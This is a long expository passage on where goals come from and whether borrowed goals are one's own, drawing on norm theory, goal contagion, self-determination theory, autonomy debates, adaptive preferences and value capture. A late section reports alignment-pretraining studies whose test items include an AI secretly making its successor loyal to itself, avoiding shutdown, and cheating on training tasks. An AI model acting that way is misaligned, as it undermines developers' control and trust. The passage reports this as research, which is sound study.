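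A student's reason for wanting to become a doctor affects which discoveries would undermine that goal. If her parents said they would be just as proud of a lawyer, a student who wanted only their approval would no longer have a reason to prefer medicine. If she learned that they would have given any child the same advice because a cousin once did well as a surgeon, their opinion would be poor evidence about whether she should become a doctor, but she could still win their approval by becoming one. Neither discovery would necessarily affect a student who has come to value healing for its own sake.

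This test can fail if her parents' opinion convinced her that medicine is worth wanting for its own sake. Like the collector with the forged pen, she might then lose interest if she stopped trusting them, even though she had wanted medicine as an end.

She might also have adopted a different goal from the one her parents had in mind, and want for its own sake to be a daughter who doesn't let them down. If they decided they wanted her to go into law instead, she would switch, even if they never praised her for it. An onlooker could easily mistake this for a desire for approval. The difference might show after her parents died, since many people carry out a dead parent's wishes when nobody is left to thank them.

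### Social norms and conditional preferences

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains social norms by two kinds of belief about a group. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough members behave a certain way. A normative expectation is a belief that enough members think one ought to behave that way, and may punish those who don't. People follow a social norm when they prefer to conform on condition that they hold both beliefs. A convention, such as a shared sign language, needs only the empirical expectation, because anyone who wants to communicate already has a reason to use the signs that others use.

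Suppose the junior doctors on the student's ward all stay for an hour after their shift. She sees them do it and believes they would disapprove if she left, so she stays too. Her preference for staying late is conditional, because she would go home on time if she moved to a hospital where everyone else did.

Bicchieri uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to show how a norm changes what people want to do. For example, two students can each share their lecture notes or keep them to themselves. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one student, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

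| Her choice | The other shares | The other keeps notes back |
|---|---|---|
| Without a norm: share | 3 | 1 |
| Without a norm: keep back | 4 | 2 |
| With a norm: share | 4 | 1 |
| With a norm: keep back | 2 | 3 |

Without a norm, a student does better by keeping her notes to herself, whatever the other student does. With a norm of sharing, she does better by sharing if she expects the other to share, and by keeping her notes to herself otherwise. The norm has made it unattractive to take someone's notes and give nothing in return. This may be because she fears a bad reputation or because she now cares about fairness, but Bicchieri points out that we can't distinguish such reasons with game theory alone.

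Bicchieri's account separates a conditional preference for conforming from a preference for what the norm stands for. Her most extreme example is honour killing, in which men kill a female relative who they think has shamed the family. Killers have repeatedly testified that their relatives and neighbours expected them to do it. Bicchieri presumes that killing a sister or daughter is psychologically very hard, which is why the community has to push men to do it. Such a man may not want to kill for the sake of honour, and his behaviour could change if his expectations did. By contrast, a religious man who wears a skullcap as part of his compact with God, whether or not anyone else wears one, isn't following a convention.

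Most norm-following therefore looks like a way to gain approval or avoid blame. But Bicchieri, crediting the economist Robert Sugden, allows that people sometimes comply because they think others have a right to expect it. They resemble the student who wants, for its own sake, not to let her parents down, although this motive may be hard to separate from a wish to avoid guilt.

She also imagines the last person alive on earth, with nobody else left to follow norms or expect others to. He used to race motorcycles with a group who all wore red bandannas. He might still wear his out of nostalgia, but it would no longer signal anything. The example illustrates well that norms depend on shared beliefs, but it is a poor test of terminal goals. The last person can't be honest with anybody either, yet he may have valued honesty for its own sake when other people were alive.

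Norms can survive when nobody likes them. Each junior doctor may think the extra hour is pointless but assume that the others stay because they believe in it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each doctor's behaviour misleads the rest, and a visitor might think the whole ward feels a devotion that none of them does. Telling the doctors that their colleagues also find the hour pointless may not end the practice, because they have to believe it and trust that the others will start going home.

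The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that people mostly conform because they have internalized their society's norms, beginning in the family. Bicchieri doubts that this explains conformity in general. If it did, norms would change slowly, but attitudes to smoking and sex have changed fast. People would also tend to act on their own views of what is right, but many studies have failed to find this. What people think their group believes predicts their behaviour better than their own views do. She accepts that most people have internalized some moral norms, such as the one against gratuitous harm. But many other norms are default rules, closer to habits than to terminal goals, which people follow without thinking until the drawbacks become obvious.

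### What others do against what they approve of

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied whether people are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they expect others to think one ought to do. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with another player, who has no say. Before choosing, some dictators learned that most others had been fair (giving at least 40%) or selfish (giving 20% or less). Some learned instead what other dictators thought one ought to give. Another group received conflicting information, for example that most people approved of fairness but acted selfishly.

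More dictators divided the money fairly after reading that fairness was common, or that others approved of it, than after reading the same about selfishness. The proportions of fair divisions were about the same in the two conflicting conditions, as though both kinds of information had equal influence. But when Bicchieri and Xiao analysed the dictators' own beliefs, they found that empirical expectations predicted behaviour. Dictators who expected others to be fair tended to be fair themselves, and their beliefs about what others thought right did not significantly improve the prediction.

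The second result is weaker than it sounds. Generous people may expect generosity from others because they are generous themselves, in which case their choice would explain their expectation. This problem doesn't arise in the conflicting conditions, because the experimenters decided what each person read. In those conditions, the two kinds of information had similar influence. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, call the results somewhat inconclusive and point out that there was no comparison group without any information.

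Their own experiment suggested the opposite. They recruited 1,200 people online to act as dictators and gave each a dollar to divide. Some read that most people gave at least a certain amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read a suggestion that they give one of these amounts, and a comparison group read an irrelevant sentence about the ages of online workers. The suggestions made people more likely to give the suggested amount, but the statements about what most people did had no clear effect.

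A suggestion isn't quite a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense, because it doesn't tell people that other players agree with it. Participants may have been trying to please the experimenters, or the recipients, who saw the same sentence. The comparison group, which read sentences unrelated to sharing, also gives an idea of how much such results can vary by chance. Among those who read that most workers were at least 20 years old, 48% gave half the money or more, compared with 38% of those who read that most were under 50.

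Raihani and McAuliffe also describe a field study in which 287 American households learned how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but households that had been using less than average began to use more. Adding a smiling or frowning face to the message prevented this increase. People could learn what was normal from the comparison alone, and the face added information about what others approved of. Both kinds of expectation seem able to change behaviour, but the evidence doesn't establish that one is generally stronger.

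It also doesn't show that people want to conform for its own sake. In *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012), most dictators looked at information about other people when it was free, and they were equally likely to choose either kind. But more than 80% wouldn't pay even a very small amount for it. Someone who wanted above all to do as others do would presumably pay a little to find out what others do. Perhaps these dictators thought they already knew, or perhaps they preferred not to know, since ignorance might make it easier to keep the money.

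### Can people catch a goal?

Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004), in *Goal contagion*, proposed that people can also take on a goal from someone else without noticing. In their account, an observer first infers the goal behind another person's behaviour, quickly and without meaning to. If the goal seems attractive, the observer then adopts it and pursues it by whatever means are available. This differs from mimicry because the observer copies the aim rather than the movements.

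*The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* (Wessler and Hansen, 2017) describes one of the six original studies. Participants read about someone who worked on a farm, either as a volunteer or for money. They then learned that they would do a short task with a computer mouse and, if enough time remained, could do another to earn money. Those who had read about paid work finished the first task faster, and the effect was larger among people who needed money. Participants reported no awareness that the story had influenced them.

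In the first three studies, the effects depended on the strength of the goal, suited the circumstances and persisted, which are signs that people were really pursuing a goal. In the last three, participants did not adopt a goal when the other person pursued it in an unacceptable way, apparently because this made the goal itself unattractive, which would mean they were not copying blindly.

Loersch, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of social groups on goal contagion*, replaced the stories with videos of two men playing racquetball, either competitively or cooperatively. Ohio State students who saw the competitive game later chose more competitive tactics when imagining themselves as football coaches, but only if the video was labeled as showing players from Ohio State rather than Toronto. In another study, participants solved a word puzzle alongside someone who secretly worked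 for the experimenters and always found more words. Men who had watched the competitive video felt worse about losing than men who had watched the cooperative one. This is a clever measure because losing should matter more to someone who wants to win, but only 12 men took part in that study.

Larger and more careful studies have been less encouraging. Wessler and Hansen published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only what worked. In their first pilot study, people read about a student called Anita who either studied in the library or chatted with friends in a café. If reading about Anita studying brought academic goals to mind, it should have made people more likely to sort ambiguous words as "academic", but it didn't. In addition, 23 of the 67 participants suspected that the story was meant to influence them, which is a problem for a theory about unnoticed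 influence. One of the two main studies did find more goal contagion when the other person seemed psychologically close.

Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021), in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?*, combined 48 effects from studies with 4,751 participants. People who had seen goal-directed behaviour differed from those who hadn't by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small. But the 35 effects from ordinary published studies averaged 0.42, while the 13 from unpublished studies and registered reports averaged −0.01. Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results, so publication doesn't depend on how the study turns out.

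This gap suggests that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. One correction for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.32, which includes zero. Other corrections gave estimates from −0.12 to 0.33. If 0.15 is right, about 20 people would have to observe a goal for it to influence one of them. Brohmer and colleagues also looked for conditions that would strengthen the effect, such as more popular goals or videos instead of texts, and found none that clearly did.

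Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the unpublished studies came from Brohmer's own laboratory and tested some different goals, such as physical activity. The people who coded the studies often disagreed at first about which results to count, but the overall average was similar whichever coder's choices the team used.

We would learn little about terminal goals even from an effect of 0.30. Nearly everyone in the farm study already wanted money, and those who needed it most reacted most, so the story may just have reminded them of a goal they had. The experimenters also measured the effect within minutes. It is still plausible that seeing someone pursue a goal sometimes makes an existing goal more prominent for a while. The meta-analysis left out studies of role models, so it isn't evidence against more deliberate influence. The student may still have decided to become a hospice doctor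 after a month of watching the consultant she admires.

### Imitated desires and useless steps

In *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel* (1961), the French critic René Girard made a much bolder claim than goal contagion, arguing that beyond basic needs people don't know what to want, so they copy the desires of a model. Don Quixote wants to be a knight errant because he has read about Amadis of Gaul, a hero of chivalric romance. When the model is close at hand, the two become rivals for the same thing, which makes each want it more. Some experiments fit part of this. In 2012, Lebreton and colleagues found that people rated objects such as toys and clothes as more desirable after seeing someone else act to get them. But other people's interest can also put someone off. Berger and Heath reported in 2008 that students gave up a charity wristband after a dormitory with a geeky reputation began to wear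 it. Girard's followers could call this imitation in reverse, but a theory that counts both copying and avoidance as evidence is hard to test. The student may have copied her love of the cello from an older cousin, but Girard's account still needs someone who came to love it without copying.

Children copy even actions that serve no purpose. In 2005, Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, adding some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them but the children kept copying them. Lyons and colleagues argued in 2007 that children wrongly believe the steps are necessary, since they kept performing them even after being told to leave out anything silly. On that view, children treat the adult's behaviour as evidence about how the box works. Later work by Kenward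 suggested that children see the steps as part of how one ought to open the box, because they protested when a puppet left them out. Approval also seems to matter. Nielsen and Blank found in 2011 that children who had watched one adult use the useless steps and another skip them were more likely to include the steps when the first adult stayed in the room. If a child performs the steps only in front of that adult, doing it "properly" is not yet an end in itself. Protesting at the puppet is better evidence that the child cares about the rule itself, though a child could protest just to show an adult that she knows it.

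### From pressure to endorsement

Children who tidy their rooms to avoid a scolding sometimes grow into adults who care about tidiness. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan call this change internalization, and their self-determination theory distinguishes four forms of motivation. Suppose the student's tutor demands that she practise taking blood every evening.

- External regulation: she practises because the tutor checks and will fail her if she doesn't.
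- Introjection: nobody checks any more, but she would feel ashamed to skip an evening.
- Identification: she agrees that the practice matters, because patients suffer when a doctor is clumsy.
- Integration: she has also fitted this into the rest of what she cares about, such as being gentle with frightened people, so that it no longer competes with her other values.

A person doesn't have to pass through every form in order. Someone who hears a good explanation might go straight from pressure to identification, and someone else might practise out of shame for an entire career.

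None of these forms makes practising a terminal goal. Deci and Ryan classify even integrated motivation as extrinsic, because the person acts for a result they value and not because the activity interests them. If a machine began to take blood painlessly, a student who had fully integrated the practice could give it up without regret. She might instead have adopted the value behind it, sparing patients pain, as a terminal goal. Internalization concerns how far she endorses a motive, and she can fully endorse a means. Whether a motive is less her own because it began as someone else's demand is a separate question, which matters for value capture and for preferences that people adapt to narrow circumstances.

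In 1994, Deci and colleagues tested what helps people internalize a demand. They asked students to do a very dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. They varied whether they gave a meaningful reason for the task, whether they acknowledged that it might be boring, and whether their wording conveyed choice or pressure. Afterwards they left each student alone for a while, free to carry on with the task or do something else.

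All three kinds of support made students more likely to carry on. Among students given two or three supports, those who carried on longer tended to report more choice and enjoyment and to find the task more useful, while among those given one or none, carrying on longer tended to go with less choice, enjoyment and perceived usefulness. Deci and colleagues concluded that the first group had integrated the demand, whereas the second had only introjected it and kept going under inner pressure.

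Students in both groups could look equally committed while alone with the task. If their reports are accurate, the experiment therefore shows how to separate two motives that produce the same behaviour. But it lasted one session and used a task that nobody had much reason to care about. A student given a good reason may also have carried on because the task now seemed useful, in which case she came to endorse it as a means without acquiring a new terminal goal.

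A much larger experiment, reported by Legate and colleagues in 2022, gave mixed results. It tested messages about keeping a distance from others during the COVID-19 pandemic on 25,718 people in 89 countries. Compared with no message, a shaming one increased motivation based on guilt, shame and fear of what others would think, as the theory predicts. But a message that emphasised personal choice did not make people endorse distancing more, and neither message changed what they intended to do. These results suggest that shame is easier to produce than conviction. The experiment did not repeat the 1994 one, since most participants already had views about the pandemic. A single short message is also a weak substitute for years with a considerate parent or tutor.

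### Growing into a description

People sometimes influence each other by describing motives rather than making demands. If a grandmother tells a visitor that her six-year-old granddaughter "has always wanted to help people," the child may try to live up to the description even if it is wrong. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that much everyday talk about beliefs and desires shapes people in this way, a process Zawidzki calls mindshaping. Such talk also helps to explain and predict what people do, which is usually taken to be its purpose. If someone says she wants to be a doctor but never opens a book, others have a reason to be surprised or to complain, so she has a reason to act as a person with that goal would. If everyone does this, people become easier to predict, partly through their own efforts.

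A description could influence the child through any of the three relations. She may want to please her grandmother, take the remark as evidence of what she is like, or come to care about helping people for its own sake. McGeer and Zawidzki's argument doesn't require the last of these. Someone can keep up a reputation for kindness for years because losing it would be embarrassing.

Some experiments support the general idea. In 1975, Miller, Brickman and Bolen reported that schoolchildren whose teachers repeatedly told them they were tidy littered less than children whose teachers told them they ought to be tidy, and that the difference lasted after the messages stopped. Jussim and Harber's 2005 review of research on teachers' expectations found that these do influence pupils' performance, but usually only a little. Teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations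 are often accurate.

Subtle descriptions of people may have even less effect. In 2011, Bryan and colleagues reported that Americans were more likely to turn out when asked how important it was to them to "be a voter" rather than "to vote". A larger field experiment by Gerber and colleagues in 2016 found no such effect. All these studies measured what people did, so the tidy children might have been protecting a flattering reputation or might have come to dislike litter. Checking whether they picked it up when nobody else was around would have helped to tell which.

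### Language models and stories about AI

A similar hypothesis exists about language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text in enormous collections of writing. These collections contain many descriptions of how AI systems behave, including novels about murderous computers and research on how AI might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions influence how a model behaves when it plays the role of an AI assistant.

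The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. One version learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of invented documents, AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high, and in the other they behaved badly.

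The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. One asked the model to imagine designing its own successor. It could make the successor follow its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but no documents matched the other 1,503. The models chose the bad option this often:

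| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on unfamiliar questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to them. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had learned from bad examples now behaved better than the ordinary one. It should have behaved worse if models simply came to behave as they were described. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment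 that introduced them later in training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a follow-up on a more capable model. Researchers trained versions of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on documents from the same collection, then trained them further in reasoning. They left out the usual safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect. On the original multiple-choice questions, the differences were in the expected direction but smaller than before. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat a model trained on neither. On tasks such as writing code to meet an impossible requirement, the models' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may have made AI safety a more prominent topic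 for the model.

A change in how often a model picks an option is therefore weak evidence that its terminal goals have changed. The model may have learned what a document about an AI assistant is likely to say next, much as an applicant learns what interviewers like to hear. Tice and colleagues also designed the bad options to be useful for many different goals. A single choice between two options can't show whether a model that avoids being shut down values its survival for its own sake, values it as a means to finishing its work, or is just continuing a familiar kind of story.

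The comparison with mindshaping is loose in another way. The grandmother describes a particular child, who knows that people will notice if she doesn't live up to the description. But training adjusts a model to predict a document whether or not anyone will hold the model to what the document says about AI.

Changing the circumstances gives a better test. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of rules even when it cost them money. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the rules and profit favoured the same crew. When the rules and profit later favoured different crews, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the rules, the resulting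 model followed the rules only 13% of the time.

In conversation, though, both models described the charter accurately and endorsed it about equally often. Baines and colleagues also varied the price of the crew that the rules required. The model without the conflicting examples kept choosing that crew as it became more expensive, while the other chose it less and less. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap between statements and behaviour. In that study, invented documents taught a model that cheating on its training tasks was compatible with being well behaved. The model upheld this belief even in debate, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that came with learning to cheat.

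## Is a goal taken from other people less one's own?

The medical student's parents expected her to become a doctor long before she wanted to, so she sometimes wonders whether the goal is really hers. Knowing where it came from won't settle the question, because she also got her honesty from her parents, her love of the cello from an older cousin and her idea of a good doctor from a hospice consultant. If a goal belonged to whoever had it first, she could call little her own beyond basic wants like food and sleep.

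People experience some of their goals as foreign. A smoker may hate his craving. A woman may realise at forty that she has spent her career competing with her brother because their father liked to compare them. Philosophers have tried to distinguish such goals from a person's own by asking whether she endorses them, how she acquired them, whether she settled for them because she couldn't have something better, and whether she has adapted them to her own life.

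None of this depends on whether the goal is terminal. The smoker may want a cigarette for its own sake and wish he didn't, while a nurse may want a reliable car only to get to work and still want it wholeheartedly.

### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential test of which desires belong to a person. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem to want their desires to be different. In a later lecture, he described people as dividing their consciousness so that they can observe their feelings as if from a distance and approve or disapprove of them (Frankfurt, 2005).

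A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. His test therefore relies on second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should move one to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stop, and he wants to act on the desire to stop. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for an addict who may have the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

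By this test, the student's wish to heal is her own if she wants to act on it, even if her parents gave her the idea. She may also practise taking blood out of shame, an introjected motive, while wishing she did it out of concern for her patients. The shame is then not her own motive, even though nobody is pressuring her any more.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. The student might want ambition to motivate her because a tutor taught her to admire ambitious people, and she might wish she didn't admire them. If she has to endorse each second-order desire with a third-order one, the series never ends. Frankfurt had answered that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question about it. Watson thought this answer was arbitrary because it doesn't explain what makes the commitment hers.

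Frankfurt later called his idea of decisive commitment "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He eventually relied on satisfaction instead. A person is satisfied with a desire if she has considered it and has no inclination to change it. Because satisfaction is the absence of an inclination, it adds no further attitude that she would need to endorse. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's revisions stop the regress, but doubts that they adequately explain what makes someone a person. Michael Bratman pointed out that exhaustion or depression can also leave people with no inclination to change. After a month of night shifts, the student may be too tired to wish for a different life but still not have embraced this one.

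Watson preferred to distinguish desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasted two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worth something but celibacy is worth more, so he knows he is giving something up. The other believes his desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by resisting them.

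We can't tell whether a desire comes from a person's values just by knowing what she wants. Watson observes that someone may want to eat because he is hungry, wants to be well nourished or finds eating pleasant. Two students may both want to practise medicine, one because she thinks healing is worthwhile, and the other because she panics at the thought of letting her parents down, though she sees nothing good in medicine or in pleasing them. Only the first student's goal expresses her values.

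Watson's test can give odd results when a person's values are worse than her desires. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, because everyone around him has taught him that. He helps Jim anyway and thinks he is wicked for it. By Watson's test, Huck's conscience is his own and his loyalty to Jim is not, which seems backwards. Watson conceded in 1987 that people can act freely without doing what they value most. For example, the student may stay late at a quartet rehearsal the night before an exam, knowing she ought to go home, and feel that the choice is entirely her own.

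Both tests also assume that endorsement comes from the person, although other people can instil it along with the desire. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She wears the clothes he likes, moves house when he wants to, and forms few preferences of her own. Since she thinks this is how a good wife lives, she passes both Frankfurt's test and Watson's.

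Andrea Westlund suggested in 2003 that such a woman's deference is her own if she is prepared to answer for it. When a friend asks why she always gives way, she passes this test if she explains what she values in the arrangement and takes the friend's doubts seriously, but not if she can only repeat that her husband knows best. The student could apply the same test when her friend keeps asking why she wants to be a doctor. A ready answer isn't enough, since she also had one for her admission interview. To pass, she has to treat the question as one she must answer herself, rather than one her parents have answered for her.

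### How the desire came about

Other philosophers think that a person's present attitudes can't settle the question, because it also matters how she came to have them. John Christman proposed a test of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). In outline, a desire is a person's own if it meets three conditions:

- She did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
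- Nothing that prevents self-reflection, such as hypnosis or a drug, explains why she didn't resist.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

A goal that comes from an ordinary upbringing can pass this test. The student's parents talked about medicine over dinner and took her to a hospital open day, and she doesn't mind that they did. But suppose she discovers that they also asked her cello teacher to tell her she had no talent. If she would have resisted at the time had she known, her preference for medicine over music fails the test, even though she endorses it today.

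The test has trouble with people who resisted something they now value. A man whose mother made him practise scales may love the piano and be glad she did. Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on its history, and the pianist would not. But that history also shaped how he reflects. A sufficiently thorough indoctrination would teach people to approve of indoctrination, and Christman can rule out such cases only by arguing that indoctrination prevents genuine reflection. Many strict but ordinary families also discourage questions, so it is hard to say which upbringings prevent it.

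Alfred Mele's test in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) doesn't depend on what the person thinks of her past. In his example, Ann is a tireless philosopher who chose that life after years of thought. Beth is equally gifted but also cares about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and give Beth the same values without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up wanting to work as Ann does, and she endorses this desire when she reflects on it.

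Frankfurt's test can't distinguish the two women. Mele thinks that Beth's new values are not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to consider, accept or resist them, and because she can't now get rid of them. He would judge the case differently if she had arranged the procedure herself. Parents usually influence a child through reasons, examples and praise, which she can increasingly assess for herself. Mele's test is harder to apply to a three-year-old, who has little ability to assess anything and so little for her parents to bypass.

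Critics reply that Ann and Beth are now identical in every way that could affect how they run their lives, with the same values, the same ability to question them and the same reasons for keeping them. If Ann governs herself, Beth seems to as well. Frankfurt accepted this conclusion, because he thought it matters whether people identify with what moves them, not what caused them to do so.

In another version of the objection, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of Ann. Nobody has bypassed the duplicate's judgment, since she didn't exist a moment ago, so Mele can allow that her goals are her own. But then the duplicate owns her goals and Beth does not, though they have identical minds and neither chose what she wants. The difference seems to be that the dean wronged Beth by destroying her values and denying her a say in what replaced them. One can condemn that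 and still accept that the new values are now Beth's, particularly if she lives by them for twenty years, questions them and changes a few.

The same point comes up in a recent exchange about AI. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* defends the claim that interactions with AI systems can change people's values without their noticing and alienate them from their own identity. It reports two objections from Aboodi (2025). The first is that such shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but aren't a separate problem in themselves. The second is that only Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies worry about authenticity in this way. The first objection fits Beth's case well, since most of what is disturbing about it is what the dean did. It fits less well when nobody intends the change, as when a student gradually absorbs her classmates' ambitions.

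### Wanting less because one can get less

Circumstances can also change what people want, even when nobody is trying to influence them. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have, and so spare themselves frustration. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available, as a Stoic might.

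Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and has found that she prefers the country, will probably keep that preference if her chances of moving change. The fox's opinion of grapes depends only on whether he can reach them. Changing which options are available can therefore help to distinguish the two. Suppose the student wanted to be a surgeon until she learned that the surgical rota was impossible for anyone looking after a small child, and now says surgery is just plumbing. If the hospital changed the rota and her interest returned, her contempt for surgery was probably sour grapes. If it didn't return, she may have learned something about herself, or been away from surgery too long to remember what she liked about it.

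Martha Nussbaum was concerned with people who had never wanted what they were denied. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Men earned more for lighter work and could be promoted, but Jayamma took this to be how things were, so she didn't protest. Elster's account fits her badly, because his fox had wanted the grapes before he gave them up.

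Nussbaum also points out that many adaptations do people good. Children who want to fly like birds grow out of it, and nobody thinks they should have kept the wish. She therefore criticises an adapted preference by what the person goes without, using a list of things that everyone should be able to have or do, such as being healthy and having some control over one's work. By that standard, the fault in Jayamma's case lies in her wages and prospects, and her acceptance of them could still have been her own.

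Serene Khader made this separation explicit in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She defines a preference as troubling if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and the person formed it in bad conditions and would probably give it up in better ones. Khader denies that such preferences show a lack of autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may have correctly concluded that she depends on the goodwill of the in-laws who control the food. Saying that she doesn't know her own mind would be false and insulting, and it would give outsiders an excuse to decide for her.

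In 2002 Uma Narayan raised a similar complaint about Western discussions of veiling. Women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi said they found the veil uncomfortable and restrictive, but it also gave them standing, and they would have lost a lot by refusing it. Narayan thought many such women accepted the veil's restrictions in return for its benefits, while outsiders tended to see them either as prisoners who rejected veiling entirely or as dupes who accepted it entirely. Elizabeth Barnes has made the related argument that if others dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation, nothing disabled people say about their own lives can count as evidence.

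These replies are persuasive about ownership, and they also suggest that observers sometimes mistake an instrumental goal for a terminal one. The woman who eats last may eat less to keep peace in the household and have enough influence to protect her children, and she would stop if she had an income of her own. An aid worker who concluded that she doesn't value her health would then be wrong. But someone else may sincerely believe that she deserves less than her brothers, and one can argue with that belief, as one would with anybody's, without treating it as a symptom.

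### Value capture

Jayamma had few options, but people with plenty of them can also take over goals that suit them badly. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
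3. That version, without any modification, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen's first example is a couple, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

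He doesn't object to values that begin with other people. A friend taught him to love jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. Because he adapted what she taught him, it wasn't value capture. Callard's aspirants also start with borrowed reasons and hope to outgrow them. Many people buy a step counter because they want it to motivate them, so consent doesn't prevent value capture.

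His main case study is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the *US News & World Report* law-school rankings. Before the rankings, some American law schools concentrated on research, some on corporate work and others on serving local communities, so applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, a school that pursued an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most schools reorganised themselves around what the rankings measured, chiefly entering students' grades and admission test scores and graduates' employment. Drawing on Nguyen's later book, Rothfeld (2026), in *A philosopher’s case for living playfully without keeping score*, reports that some schools even encouraged applications from people they expected to turn down, because a higher rejection rate improved their position.

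The schools' behaviour can be explained without value capture, since an administrator who thinks the rankings are absurd may still pursue a higher rank to keep the school open. Nguyen thinks the applicants are the clearer example, because Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and found that most participants seemed to care about rank directly, not just because employers did. But people who discuss rankings online may care about them more than other applicants do. An applicant may also treat rank as evidence of good teaching, and would then lose interest in it if she learned that the formula hardly measures teaching. If she learned this, and also that employers ignored the rankings, but still wanted the higher-ranked school, value capture would be a better explanation.

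A person can use a measure without letting it replace the value it was meant to serve. Someone who wants to feel stronger and less clumsy may count steps for a few months, then ask whether his body works better and whether he is happier. If not, he tries something else. An aspiring immigration lawyer may want a well-ranked school for the influence it will bring, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy, because the person uses the richer value to decide whether to keep the measure. But he has met people who began this way and realized years later that they had forgotten why they started wearing a Fitbit.

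Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged but lead her to use an external measure to judge whether she has lived up to them. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but count citations to decide which of her papers succeeded. The student may say at both twenty and twenty-five that she wants to be a good doctor, but at twenty-five she judges her month by her exam percentile and the number of procedures in her logbook.

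In Henry Richardson's terms, she has specified her end, but she took the specification from the medical school and never checked whether it suits her. She now sees her percentile as what being a good doctor consists in, rather than as a means to it. If her friend asked what she wanted for its own sake, she would give the same answer as before, and neither of them would notice the change.

### Why institutional measures are narrow

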